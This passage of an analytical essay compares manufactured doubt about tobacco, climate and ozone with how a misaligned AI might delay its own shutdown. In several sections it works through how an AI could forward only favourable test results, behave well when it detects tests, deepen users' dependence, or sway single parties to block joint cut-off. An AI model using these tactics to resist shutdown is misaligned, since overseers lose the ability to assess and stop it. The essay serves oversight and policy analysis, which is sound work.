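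In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by the company's researchers. They found 16 temperature projections, made between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with the temperatures that followed. They counted a projection as accurate if its difference from the observed temperatures was indistinguishable from zero, given the uncertainties. Between 63% and 83% met this test, depending on the method of comparison and on whether several scenarios in one graph counted separately. The company's own models scored 72% on a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than predicting no change. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

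These results depend on hindsight. Exxon's managers in 1982 had a forecast that turned out to be right, which is different from knowing at the time that it was right. A projection with wide error bars also finds it easier to pass the test. And the company did not keep all of this work secret, since five of the twelve documents that contained projections were peer-reviewed papers. (Two of the three researchers have advised plaintiffs in lawsuits against the industry.)

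But we don't need hindsight to fault what executives said later. In 2000 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote that climate science was too uncertain to support reasonable predictions. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, still described the main causes of climate change as uncertain. By then the company's scientists had been making reasonable predictions for more than thirty years, and anyone at headquarters could have checked the early ones against measured temperatures.

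### How a few scientists can look like half the field

In December 1997, governments meeting in Kyoto agreed on a treaty that would require rich countries to cut emissions. The following April, Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute circulated a draft plan to persuade Americans that the science did not support the treaty. People from Exxon, Chevron, the Marshall Institute and several campaign groups had helped write it. *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) defined victory as the point when ordinary citizens and journalists "understand" that climate science is uncertain, and when news coverage "reflects balance".

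The planners proposed to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate, so that they would appear as "new faces". They also wanted a data centre, with up to twenty respected climate scientists on its advisory board, as an alternative to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They budgeted $2 million up to November 1998, with more to follow for the centre. Thousands of people study the climate, but these plans needed only up to twenty-five scientists. Even so small a group could supply dissenters to many newspapers, because a newspaper that wants one voice from each side needs only one.

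Walker's draft is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it records only an intention. Many of the planners may have believed their claim that most "true climate scientists" agreed with them. Klepper (2022), reporting for the Associated Press, attributes many Americans' continuing rejection of the scientific consensus partly to the industry's long campaign, but the draft alone can't show how much of the plan anyone carried out or how many people it persuaded.

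*The Climate Deception Dossiers* (2015), a collection assembled by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organisation, includes the coal industry's forged letters to members of Congress. It also covers the Information Council on the Environment, which the coal industry set up, and ExxonMobil's funding of Wei-Hock Soon, a Smithsonian researcher who attributed recent warming largely to the Sun. A legislator who received a letter, a leaflet and a scientific paper might well have taken them for three independent signs of disagreement.

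A newer study of what Exxon told its own staff, Akselrad and Proctor's *INDRA* (2026), describes a research tool that combines several industry archives and uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to read them. The researcher chooses the documents, up to roughly the length of five scholarly books at a time, and the model may use only those. The tool labels any sentence that relies on the model's background knowledge or on inference, and an ordinary program checks every quotation against the source. In the developers' own tests, the tool invented none of 3,643 quotations, though it attributed about one in 200 to the wrong document.

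Akselrad and Proctor found 241 documents by Exxon that contained the word "climate", with 1,547 uses in total. According to an analysis by the tool they used, no company magazine from 1931 to 1991 used the word to mean a planet-wide system. In September 1992, the employee newsletter *Exxon Today* ran an article headed "Facts Belie Greenhouse Scare", next to another that relied on a Marshall Institute study. In November 1997, just before the Kyoto meeting, the newsletter described the link between fossil fuels and warming as "only a belief, shrouded in uncertainty". Similar articles appeared until at least 1999.

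Akselrad and Proctor call this a coordinated internal denial campaign. The series of articles shows that employees received a consistent message, though the coordination is an inference. The finding fits Walker's draft, whose writers wanted senior people in the industry to recognise the uncertainties so that they would be "stronger ambassadors". Many of those who repeated the doubts outside the company may therefore have believed them, because they had learned them at work.

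The study has weak points. The public archive of internal fossil-fuel documents has only tens of thousands of pages, a tiny fraction of what tobacco lawsuits released, and a search for "climate" misses documents that use only euphemisms. In one test, the model produced a face-value reading of the newsletters, in which Exxon treated climate as a debated but serious physical question. Akselrad and Proctor rejected this reading because other historians had already shown that the company was campaigning against the science. They are probably right, but their correction relied on evidence from outside the documents. Proctor also testifies for plaintiffs against cigarette makers.

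Supran and colleagues offer a way to measure how much scientists really disagreed. On average, ExxonMobil's projections implied 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. Within the margin of error, that matches the average of 18 projections that academic and government scientists published between 1970 and 2007. This compares forecasts rather than opinions, so it doesn't measure what share of climate scientists dissented. But it does show that ExxonMobil's own modellers got the same answer as other scientists, even though the company had perhaps the most to gain from a different one.

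### A treaty signed before the proof

CFCs seemed ideal at first because they were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. Companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and, later, electronics factories. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The makers replied that this was an unproven theory. DuPont, the largest of them, promised in a 1975 advertisement to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Robert Kehoe had made a similar promise about lead, and both promises left the product on sale in the meantime.

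The first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, contained no limits on CFCs. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says that those who had wanted controls were disappointed to get a programme of research and monitoring instead. Then British scientists reported that about a third or more of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

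Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 on surprisingly thin evidence. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiating team, told a Senate committee eighteen years later that the models had predicted no global loss of ozone for at least twenty years at existing levels of emissions (Benedick 2005). He recalled that the existing measurements of harmful ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease, and that most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause. Benedick helped to make the treaty and had some reason to emphasise its boldness, but the dates support his account. In an earlier article, he placed the proof that CFCs were causing the hole in March 1988, six months after the signing.

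The ozone hole served as a warning that moved governments to act, even though its cause was in dispute. Public alarm probably had less influence. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* cites an American poll from the winter after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, in which ozone ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, behind contaminated tap water.

The structure of the industry made agreement easier. A small number of chemical companies produced most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A company that could sell the replacement stood to lose much less from a ban. Governments later allowed exemptions for essential uses where users had no acceptable substitute. Wikipedia's *Montreal Protocol* gives the example of asthma inhalers.

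The negotiators also wrote rules that gave countries economic reasons to join without delay. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, under an article that UNEP's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lists as "Control of trade with non-Parties". A country that refused to join would therefore lose customers and could not profit by taking over production that members had given up. Developing countries, which had used very little of these chemicals and done little of the damage, received extra time to comply and, from 1990, money to help them. *International Ozone Policies* (2012) treats the treaty's success in including them as one of its main innovations.

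The Montreal Protocol would bind its members only after at least eleven had ratified it, and only if they accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A government could therefore sign knowing that it would not have to make cuts while most of the market carried on as before. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after the signing.

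The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required members to freeze their consumption and then reduce it in steps to half the 1986 level. The 50% cut would happen unless two-thirds of the members voting, together representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. This rule is the most relevant to manufactured doubt because opponents needed a large majority to stop a cut that was already scheduled, whereas Kehoe's rule required critics to prove harm before anything changed. Creating doubt in one or two reluctant governments would not have been enough to stop the cut.

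The negotiators expected the science to change, so they required expert assessments at least every four years from 1990. After each assessment, members could tighten the limits. *Montreal Protocol* requires that members receive any proposal six months before the meeting, try for consensus, and vote by two-thirds majority only as a last resort. A government that wanted more research could get it, and members had a date by which to discuss the results.

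Weeks after the proof came in March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments soon replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. They had taken a limited first step while the science was in dispute, but took the large one only after scientists had largely settled it. Doubt did not prevent the coalition from forming, but it may well have limited what its members were willing to do.

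### Was it the cost?

The obvious objection is that doubt had little to do with this. Dozens of industries used CFCs, but fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth many times the costs, so the country had reason to act even if others lagged. Nobody could make the same case for the Kyoto treaty with as much confidence.

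A good deal of evidence supports this. Forecasts of global ozone loss in 1987 were, if anything, less certain than the warming forecasts Laurmann had presented in 1980. If governments had been following the science alone, they might have acted on climate first. In July 1997, nine months before Walker circulated his plan, the United States Senate resolved 95 to 0 that it would not accept a climate treaty that seriously harmed the American economy or exempted developing countries. Those objections were about money and fairness, and a senator could have raised them while fully accepting that people were warming the planet.

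Kyoto also had an entry-into-force rule like Montreal's. At least 55 countries had to ratify, including rich countries that together produced at least 55% of all rich countries' 1990 emissions. The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions and withdrew its support in 2001, which left Russia, with about 17%, able to block the treaty. It took effect in 2005, more than seven years after the meeting in Kyoto. Such a rule reassures governments that are already willing to act, but it does not by itself persuade the others, and it can let a large holdout block the treaty.

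Yet the industry's planners did not think arguing from cost was enough. Walker's draft opens with a complaint that opponents of the treaty had "ceded the science and fought on the economic issues", and had lost the argument. The planners thought that arguing from cost alone made the United States look selfish and pushed its negotiators into concessions. If the science seemed weak, the same refusal would look responsible. They cited a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", in which 58% said they would be more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists doubted the evidence. The question was leading, came from an interested party, and measured only what people said they would do. Still, the result helps explain why companies with a strong economic argument also paid for a scientific one. Exxon's internal strategy papers of 1988 and 1989 had already recommended stressing both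 arguments.

The cloud company from earlier shows how cost and doubt affect a decision separately. Its threshold for a shutdown was a 10% chance of misalignment, and a campaign had lowered its estimate from 15% to 8%. If a substitute made shutdown ten times cheaper, the threshold would fall to 1%, and the same campaign would not prevent a shutdown. If shutdown instead cost half as much as the damage, the threshold would rise to 50%, and the company would not act at 15% even without a campaign.

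Doubt matters most when the evidence is already almost strong enough to make a party act, and how strong it must be depends on what acting would cost. Substitutes and trade rules probably made acting on CFCs cheap enough that the makers' objections could delay the treaty but not defeat it. Fossil fuels are harder to judge. The Senate vote suggests that the United States would have refused an expensive treaty in any case, but Walker's colleagues behaved as if opinion was close enough for doubt to be worth several million dollars. The importance of doubt may also differ between governments, and between a small first step and a large cut.

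Two cases can't settle the matter. Ozone and climate also differed in the number of people affected, the political power of the industries and the speed at which harm would appear, and there is no version of either dispute in which only one of these factors changed. Laboratory games about uncertain thresholds can vary one factor at a time. But the comparison does count against a strong form of the conjecture, in which an AI could prevent joint action indefinitely just by keeping experts in dispute, because parties that are holding back don't need to wait for the experts to agree if they can act at little expense.

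### Withholding something valuable

*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) presents the treaty as proof that people can organise to protect what they share, and as a model for other global problems. How far would that model apply to companies and governments deciding together whether to cut off an AI?

Some of the ozone agreement's methods would carry over quite well to AI. Chips, like CFCs, have few producers, and those producers could refuse to supply anyone outside the agreement. Cloud companies could promise to suspend a system if firms with, say, two-thirds of the relevant computing capacity made the same promise, which would reduce each firm's fear of losing customers to a rival. They could also agree that the system's access ends on a fixed date unless a large majority renews it. An AI that wanted to stay running would then have to persuade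 most of the companies, whereas if suspension required unanimity, it would need only one to hesitate.

A company loses less by switching off an AI if it can return to an older system or hand the work to people. A rival's AI is a less dependable substitute, because it may have the same flaw. Customers would probably ask for exemptions for essential uses, and hospitals might have a strong case. But one exempted copy of a misaligned AI might do as much harm as many, unlike an exempted asthma inhaler, which releases a small, known amount of gas.

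Gradual action is less useful against a hostile AI than it was against CFCs. Each tonne of CFCs kept out of the atmosphere left a little more ozone, so halving production helped even before anyone agreed to end it, but halving the number of copies of a hostile AI might achieve very little. A closer equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's first step would be to restrict what the AI can do, for example by blocking its internet access, while investigators examine the evidence. Governments could accept such restrictions with less proof than they would need for a permanent shutdown. They would also have to act much faster than the ozone negotiators, who set deadlines years ahead.

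Dependence, however, would make action harder over time. By 1987 manufacturers had found thousands of uses for CFCs, and Benedick describes powerful interests opposing controls as a result. Businesses may likewise come to rely on an AI for more of their work each year, and the AI could speed this up simply by being useful. If so, they will probably demand more proof before giving it up, even if nobody disputes the evidence.

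Scheduled reviews would be harder to copy for AI. In 1987, ozone scientists flew instruments through the Antarctic stratosphere and found that ozone was low where chlorine compounds were high. The air behaved the same whether or not they were measuring it. AI models can often detect a test and may behave differently during one, and their developers hold much of the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) draws on the history of energy and consumer products to recommend that governments use companies' expertise but have independent people verify their safety claims. In a coalition like Montreal's, these verifiers would need access to the AI system before the member governments had agreed that anything was wrong.

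## A mathematical model of honest science and a selective messenger

In a simulation, researchers can remove an industry's influence and leave everything else the same. Historians can't do this for the 1950s, so they can't observe how much sooner legislators would have acted without the tobacco companies. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates scientists, policy makers and one propagandist who wants the policy makers to believe something false. Even though nobody in the simulation fakes a result, the policy makers can end up almost certain of the falsehood while every scientist is almost certain of the truth.

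### How the scientists learn

The scientists choose between two options, A and B, such as an old drug and a new one. Everyone knows that A works half the time. B works either slightly more or slightly less often than A, by an amount ε (epsilon), and the scientists don't know which. In fact B is better, so its success rate is 0.5 + ε. Two economists, Bala and Goyal, introduced this set-up in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied it to scientific communities.

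Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who think B is probably better try it a fixed number of times. The others use A, which teaches them nothing about B. All of them then revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

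Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025), in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*, write out the rule for this family of models. If a scientist's belief in B was P before a study in which B succeeded k times in n trials, the new belief is:

P(new) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − P) / P) × ((0.5 − ε) / (0.5 + ε))^(2k − n))

The exponent, 2k − n, is the number of successes minus the number of failures, and only this difference determines how much a study changes the odds. Suppose B works 60% of the time, which makes ε 0.1. Each success then multiplies the odds on B by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each failure divides them by 1.5. A study with six successes in ten multiplies the odds by 2.25, and one with four successes in ten divides them by the same amount.

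A simulation stops when every scientist is more than 99% sure of B, or when all of them favour A and so stop testing B. The second outcome is a mistake that a series of early failures can cause. Weatherall and colleagues excluded those simulations, at most a tenth of the total, because they wanted to know what policy makers believe when the scientists reach the right conclusion.

The policy makers do no experiments. They start sceptical, with a belief in B between 0 and 50%. Each one hears from some of the scientists and from the propagandist, and updates on everything by the same rule.

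### Selective sharing

Selective sharing means passing on only the genuine results that favour one side. In each round the propagandist looks through all the scientists' results and sends every policy maker the studies that happened to favour A. The tobacco industry did something similar in 1954, when its research committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable studies to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers.

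Weatherall and colleagues ran each version of the simulation 1,000 times. They tried communities of 4 to 50 scientists, studies of 1 to 1,000 trials, and success rates for B from 51% to 70%. Without a propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs lagged slightly behind the scientists' but were highly accurate. When a propagandist was added, the policy makers became nearly certain that A was better across a wide range of settings.

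Policy makers were harder to fool if they listened to more of the scientists, if B's advantage was larger, or if each study had more trials. Increasing the total number of scientists did not generally help, because a policy maker who has time to follow only five scientists learns nothing directly from a sixth, while the propagandist can search the sixth scientist's studies for results that happened to make B look worse.

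Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war. On average, each round multiplies a policy maker's belief by two factors, one above 1 for the scientists' influence and one below 1 for the propagandist's. Suppose 20 scientists each test B ten times per round, and B works 60% of the time. An average study has two more successes than failures. About one study in six has more failures than successes, by an average margin of 2.8. The propagandist therefore has about three such studies to send each round, with roughly nine surplus failures between them. A policy maker who listens to four scientists hears about eight surplus successes from them, not quite enough to offset those failures, and drifts towards the falsehood. If the policy maker listens to five scientists, the surplus rises to about ten, and the drift is slowly towards the truth.

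Some results in this example reach the policy maker twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues kept this repetition in the model because repetition makes evidence more influential in real life. When they removed it, the propagandist was weaker but the pattern was much the same. Without the repetition, listening to four scientists would be enough in this example.

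If the propagandist is swaying policy makers more than the scientists are, each extra round before the scientists agree moves policy makers further from the truth. Zollman had found that scientists can benefit from communicating less, because they are then less likely to settle too early on a wrong answer. Weatherall and colleagues found that this can be bad for the public when B is only slightly better and studies are small, because the propagandist gets more time. But Ferrari and colleagues found that when there is no propagandist and people are unbiased, a highly connected scientific community makes the public less likely to favour the correct theory. So whether scientists should share results more widely seems to depend partly on whether somebody else is selectively passing those results on.

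### Biased production, and why small studies help

The propagandist's other method is biased production, which means paying for new research, running the trials exactly as an honest scientist would, and publishing only the favorable results.

The best way to do this is to divide the work into the smallest possible studies. Suppose the propagandist can fund 1,000 trials of option B, which works 60% of the time. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly show that B is better, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish. If each trial is its own study, B will fail in about 400 of them, and the propagandist can publish only those, all of them genuine.

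Honest scientists can cause the same problem by accident. If they divide 1,000 trials of B into 100 studies of ten, about 17 of these honestly conducted studies will show fewer than five successes by chance, and a propagandist can circulate them. If they run ten studies of 100 trials instead, only about 2% will show fewer than 50 successes, and they would have to repeat the programme about six times to produce one misleading study. In the simulations, dividing a fixed number of trials among more scientists made little difference to policy makers unless there was a propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues therefore suggest that funders pay for a few large studies, or that scientists combine small ones before publishing.

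When B is only very slightly better, however, larger studies can be more likely to mislead, partly because small ones often end in a tie, which is no use to the propagandist.

Producing biased research often works no better than forwarding other people's, especially when there are many scientists and the question is hard. Forwarding costs little, and readers can't dismiss the studies as industry-funded. An industry can also make favourable results more common without asking anyone to change their views. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) argue that funding can bias a field without corrupting any individual in it, as long as scientists already use different methods. In one of their cases, which Weatherall and colleagues describe, some researchers judged heart drugs by whether they reduced irregular heartbeats, and others counted deaths. Companies funded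 the first group, and the drugs did well on its measure but turned out to increase deaths.

The research can even be correct. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer, because evidence of another cause helped obscure the role of cigarettes. *Industrial Distraction* (Freeborn and O'Connor, 2024) argues that accurate and often high-quality research can mislead even rational people in this way.

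Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who has no stake in the outcome and is the policy makers' only source. The journalist reports one study favouring each option in every round, much as a US rule required broadcasters to balance their coverage of controversial topics from 1949 to 1987. The policy makers still move towards the truth, but much more slowly than if the journalist reported two studies chosen at random. With ten-trial studies and a 60% success rate, two random studies contain about four more successes than failures on average, while a balanced pair contains only about one more. Requiring balance never improved the policy makers' beliefs in any setting the researchers tried. Such a journalist might be nearly as useful as a propagandist to a party that needs only delay.

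### Policy makers who allow for the messenger

Weatherall and colleagues describe their policy makers as updating rationally, but these policy makers make the large mistake of treating the propagandist's studies as randomly selected. A real official who heard only bad news about B from the same lobbyist would probably become suspicious.

A suspicious policy maker can correct for the propagandist's selection only if she knows how the propagandist chose the studies and how many there were to choose from. In the example of the 20 scientists, suppose she knows that there are 20 studies and that the propagandist forwards every one with fewer than five successes. She receives three. She would expect about 13 if B were the worse option and worked 40% of the time, but only about three if it worked 60% of the time. The three studies are therefore strong evidence that B is better, although taken at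 face value they suggest that it is worse.

Cruder kinds of suspicion can also work. *Misinformation and higher-order evidence* (Ball, Koliousis and colleagues, 2024) simulated groups of 64 people who all shared results with one another, some of them unreliably. In the worst case, about three-quarters reported the opposite of what they had seen. If everyone trusted every report, 1.8% of the groups that reached agreement agreed on the truth. If everyone knew how common unreliable reports were and discounted all reports accordingly, 93.8% did, compared with 97.8% when all reports were reliable.

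However, the discounting groups that reached the truth were slow, typically taking 1,238 rounds, compared with 321 for groups with no unreliable members. A party that wanted delay would have got some, even though these groups eventually reached the truth. Ball and colleagues' unreliable members are also only loosely comparable to Weatherall and colleagues' propagandist, because they misreport their results, whereas the propagandist reports real ones. And officials rarely know what fraction of their information is unreliable. Weatherall and colleagues would like to see more work on policy makers who adjust for filtered evidence, and warn that some reasonable-looking rules for distrusting sources can split a community into permanent camps.

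### Is the model too simple?

Frey and Šešelja (2018) argue in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* that simulations like these do not justify conclusions about real science. They think such models could provide evidence about history, but only if modellers first showed that the results survive two kinds of change to the assumptions. Weatherall and colleagues reply that they are not relying on the simulation alone. Historians have already shown that tobacco companies used these methods, and the simulation helps explain how the methods could have worked.

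I think this reply succeeds for the mechanism but not for its size.

The simulation makes it plausible that selection alone can mislead people who follow the evidence. We can't use it to estimate how many years of the tobacco delay were due to selection, because nobody has measured how many scientists a legislator of the 1950s listened to, and that number can determine whether the scientists or the selective messenger prevails.

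Schöppl (2025), in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, argues that a choice between two options oversimplifies research, and instead models 30 people exchanging nine pieces of evidence linked by cause and effect. A quarter of them share only evidence that happens to mislead. This roughly doubled the group's average error between the 10th and 50th rounds. In the long run the group still approached the right answer, because the misleading evidence ran out and the other members found the rest. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, by contrast, scientists produce unlucky results for as long as they keep testing. Which model is more accurate probably varies by subject, but an official who had to decide in the 30th round would have been badly informed in either.

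### Small tests of AI systems

Weatherall and colleagues did not write about AI, so applying their results to AI evaluations is an inference from the model. The false belief would be that an AI is safe, and the misleading results would be tests that found no misbehavior. Suppose an AI takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of runs. A test of ten runs has a 35% chance of missing the shortcut, while a test of 100 runs would almost never miss it. If 20 teams each did ten runs, about seven could honestly report that the AI had behaved well. A messenger, whether a person or the AI itself, could forward only those seven reports, unaltered.

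It might not take many misleading studies. The cloud company described earlier put the chance of misalignment at 15% and would shut the AI down at anything above 10%. If its tests were as informative as the ten-trial studies above, a single study in which four trials pointed to misalignment and six pointed against it would lower the company's estimate to about 7%.

Small tests help the messenger, but a small number of tests may not, because a company can read five reports for itself and the messenger has fewer to choose from. The danger is greater if nobody outside the developer knows how many tests were run, since the company then can't work out what is missing the way the suspicious policy maker did.

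The model also leaves out two features of AI testing. First, its trials are independent, so running more of them brings the scientists closer to the truth. But if an AI recognises a test and behaves well because of it, 1,000 runs may just make the testers more confident in a wrong answer. The second feature helps the testers. In the model, one failure cancels one success, but a well-documented case of an AI sabotaging its overseers should count for far more than one clean run. Clean results alone would probably not outweigh it, so a messenger would also have to persuade people that the sabotage was a bug or a misunderstanding.

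## Mathematical models of joint action when information is manipulated

In the selective-messenger simulation, each policy maker forms a belief alone, and the others' decisions make no difference. But if a company stops supplying an AI and no other supplier does, it may lose a customer without cutting the AI off. The amount of doubt needed to prevent a cut-off therefore depends on how many parties must act and on what each expects the others to do.

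### All, some or any one

Suppose ten parties could each withhold something from an AI, and each independently decides to act with probability 0.95. If all ten must act to cut the AI off, the chance that they succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A campaign that lowers each party's probability to 0.85 reduces that chance to about 20%, even though each party is still very likely to act. But if any six are enough, the chance of a cut-off is still about 99% when each party's probability is 0.85.

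| Chance that each party acts | All ten needed | Any six enough | Any one enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 85% | 20% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 38% | 99.9% |
| 5% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 40% |

If any one party can stop the AI, doubt must keep every party from acting. The chance that the AI is stopped would fall below one half only if each party were less than about 7% likely to act.

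An AI running on a single site is close to this last case, since the developer, the owner of the data centre and the electricity company could each stop it. An AI with copies at ten companies is closer to the first case if one surviving copy could keep running and spread again. If the AI needs a lot of computing power to be dangerous, stopping most of the copies may be enough.

Real arrangements would probably mix these structures. Suppose an AI runs on ten sites, all of which must close, and any one of three parties can close each site. If each party acts with probability 0.5, all ten sites close about 26% of the time, compared with 0.1% if only one party could close each site.

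These figures assume that the parties judge independently, which they often won't. If all ten read the same test report and react to it in the same way, either all of them act or none do, so the group has the same 85% chance of acting as each member. With independent judgment, the chance would be 20% if all must act and close to 100% if any one is enough. A campaign against a group that needs unanimity therefore benefits when the parties judge separately, because it only has to sway one of them. If each party can act alone, the campaign does better when they all rely on a source it can influence.

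### Joint action without manipulation

The arithmetic also treats each party's probability as fixed, but a company might be willing to act with others and refuse to act alone. Economists study this with global games, in which many parties, each with slightly different information, decide whether to join an action that succeeds only if enough of them join. Carlsson and van Damme introduced these games in 1993, and Morris and Shin later used them to explain attacks on currencies. The usual example now is citizens deciding whether to revolt against a regime.

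*Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2026) sets out a simple version. The action succeeds if the share of parties that join is at least θ (theta), the regime's strength. Joining has a cost c, between 0 and 1, and each party that joins receives 1 if the action succeeds. A party that stays out gets nothing.

If everyone knew that θ was, say, 0.5, there would be two stable outcomes, and the theory could not predict which would occur. Either everyone would act because they expected the others to act, or everyone would refrain because they expected the others to refrain.

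Now suppose instead that each party sees only an estimate x, equal to θ plus a random error, and has no other information about θ (a "diffuse prior"). Low estimates encourage a party to act. Call the estimate below which parties act x\*, and the strength below which the action succeeds θ\*. Two conditions determine them:

- A party whose estimate is exactly x\* is indifferent, so it thinks the chance of success is exactly c. It expects success if θ is below θ\*, which means that its error must be larger than x\* − θ\*.
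- When the regime's strength is exactly θ\*, just enough parties act. The share acting is the share whose errors are smaller than x\* − θ\*, and this must equal θ\*.

An error is either larger or smaller than x\* − θ\*, so the two chances add up to 1. The first is c and the second is θ\*, which gives:

θ\* = 1 − c

If acting costs 0.3, the action succeeds whenever it needs less than 70% of the parties, but at a cost of 0.6 it succeeds only when it needs less than 40%. An action that needs half of the parties therefore fails at a cost of 0.6, even though each party would have gained 0.4 if all had joined, because nobody can be sure that enough others have an encouraging estimate.

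The formula does not depend on the size of the errors, so better information would not by itself help the parties. The size of the errors does affect each party's cutoff. With c = 0.3 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, parties act on any estimate below about 0.75. At a true strength of 0.7, 70% of them get such an estimate, which is just enough for their joint action to succeed.

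The formula depends on the prior being diffuse. If the parties also share a precise enough public signal, they have nearly common knowledge again, and both outcomes are possible again.

Lukyanov and Makhmudova add "partisans", who act regardless of their estimate. If partisans are a share α of the parties, the threshold becomes α + (1 − α)(1 − c). At a cost of c = 0.6, a 20% share of partisans raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.52. By the same reasoning, persuading 20% of the parties never to act would lower it to 0.32, and the rest would become more cautious because they know that fewer others are available.

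A party may also benefit from a successful action it did not join. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) includes this benefit in the cost of acting. Suppose acting costs 0.3, but a party that stays out still gets half the benefit of success. Joining then adds only 0.5 if the action succeeds, so the party joins only if the chance of success is at least 60% (0.3 divided by 0.5). Its effective cost is 0.6, and the threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.4 even without manipulation.

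### Why knowing about the manipulation may not undo it

In Edmond's model, a regime knows its own strength, θ, and can spend resources to make itself look stronger. Each citizen receives a report of θ + a plus an individual random error, where a is the amount the regime has secretly added. Economists call this signal jamming, a hidden effort to bias the information others will act on. The citizens understand what the regime wants and what resources distortion requires, and discount the reports accordingly.

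In many models of this sort, discounting fully corrects for the manipulation. For example, workers may put in extra effort to impress an employer. If none of them knows his own talent, they all choose the same effort, and the employer can subtract its effect when judging their talent. The employer is then not misled, even though the workers still bear the burden of the extra effort.

Exaggeration by Edmond's regime is harder to discount because citizens know how much a regime of each strength would exaggerate, but not how strong their own regime is. Very weak regimes don't exaggerate, since they will fall anyway, and very strong ones have little need to. Those in between do. If exaggerating lowers a regime's payoff in proportion to the size of the exaggeration, all the regimes that exaggerate imitate the same stronger regime, so citizens can't use their reports to tell them apart.

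Even this would not be enough if the citizens could pool what they know and act as a single decision maker. With very precise reports, they could infer the regime's true strength and would topple every regime weaker than 1. Edmond shows that citizens who decide separately, with equally precise reports, topple no regime whose strength is between 0 and 1. Each citizen has to guess how much the others have discounted their own reports, and holds back if the others may have discounted too little.

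Precise reports help the regime because they are close together, so a small shift can change what most citizens do. For example, when the cost of acting is 0.3, a regime of strength 0.69 is just weak enough to fall. The regime then shifts every report upwards by 0.03, and no one allows for this. If the errors in the reports have a standard deviation of 0.1, the share of citizens acting drops from 73% to 63%. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the share drops from 94% to 7%, because nearly everyone's report moves from just below the cutoff to just above it. In the full model, citizens allow for some of the shift but not all of it.

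When reports are vague, shifting them slightly changes few decisions, so the regime may not bother to manipulate them. If each further bit of distortion takes more resources than the last, and reports are vague enough, citizens can expect exaggeration and discount the reports so heavily that some regimes fall when they would otherwise have survived. Such a regime would be better off if it could credibly promise not to manipulate reports.

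More information can therefore help the regime, but in those cases more reliable information hurts it. Edmond measures reliability by what it costs the regime to shift the news. When that cost is proportional to the size of the shift, a 10% rise in reliability has exactly twice the effect of a 10% rise in quantity, in the opposite direction. His example is the Nazi government, which subsidised cheap radio sets while taking control of broadcasting. By 1939, 70% of German households owned a set. The quantity of information rose and its reliability fell, and in the model both changes help the regime.

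In the published version, Edmond (2013) separates two ways of adding information. Making each existing source more precise can make the regime harder to overthrow. Adding sources makes it easier to overthrow, because the regime must also use more resources to bias them, unless there are strong economies of scale in controlling information. That exception could matter for an AI, because a system that can write one persuasive briefing can probably write a hundred with little extra effort. But it would still need access to each source.

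In some of Edmond's numerical examples, giving citizens more information that the regime could not manipulate improved the regime's chances of survival. He calls the examples only suggestive, and with enough of this information the model returns to the threshold of 1 − c.

In *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025), a policy maker can intervene openly, rather than covertly, to make an attack less appealing. If the attackers' private information is fairly imprecise, this helps a strong policy maker and hurts a weak one.

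### Telling most people the truth

Edmond's regime can only push every report in the same direction. In *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation*, Li, Song and Zhao (2021) give the regime's defender complete control over who hears what. They find that the best policy is surprisingly mild, with some people hearing the truth and others hearing that the regime is slightly stronger than it is.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how this can work. The cost of acting is 0.6. There is a 10% chance that the regime is invincible, a 50% chance that toppling it takes 80% of the parties, and a 40% chance that it takes 60% of them. The defender follows a rule that everyone knows:

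| True state | Chance | What the parties hear |
|---|---|---|
| Invincible | 10% | All hear "invincible" |
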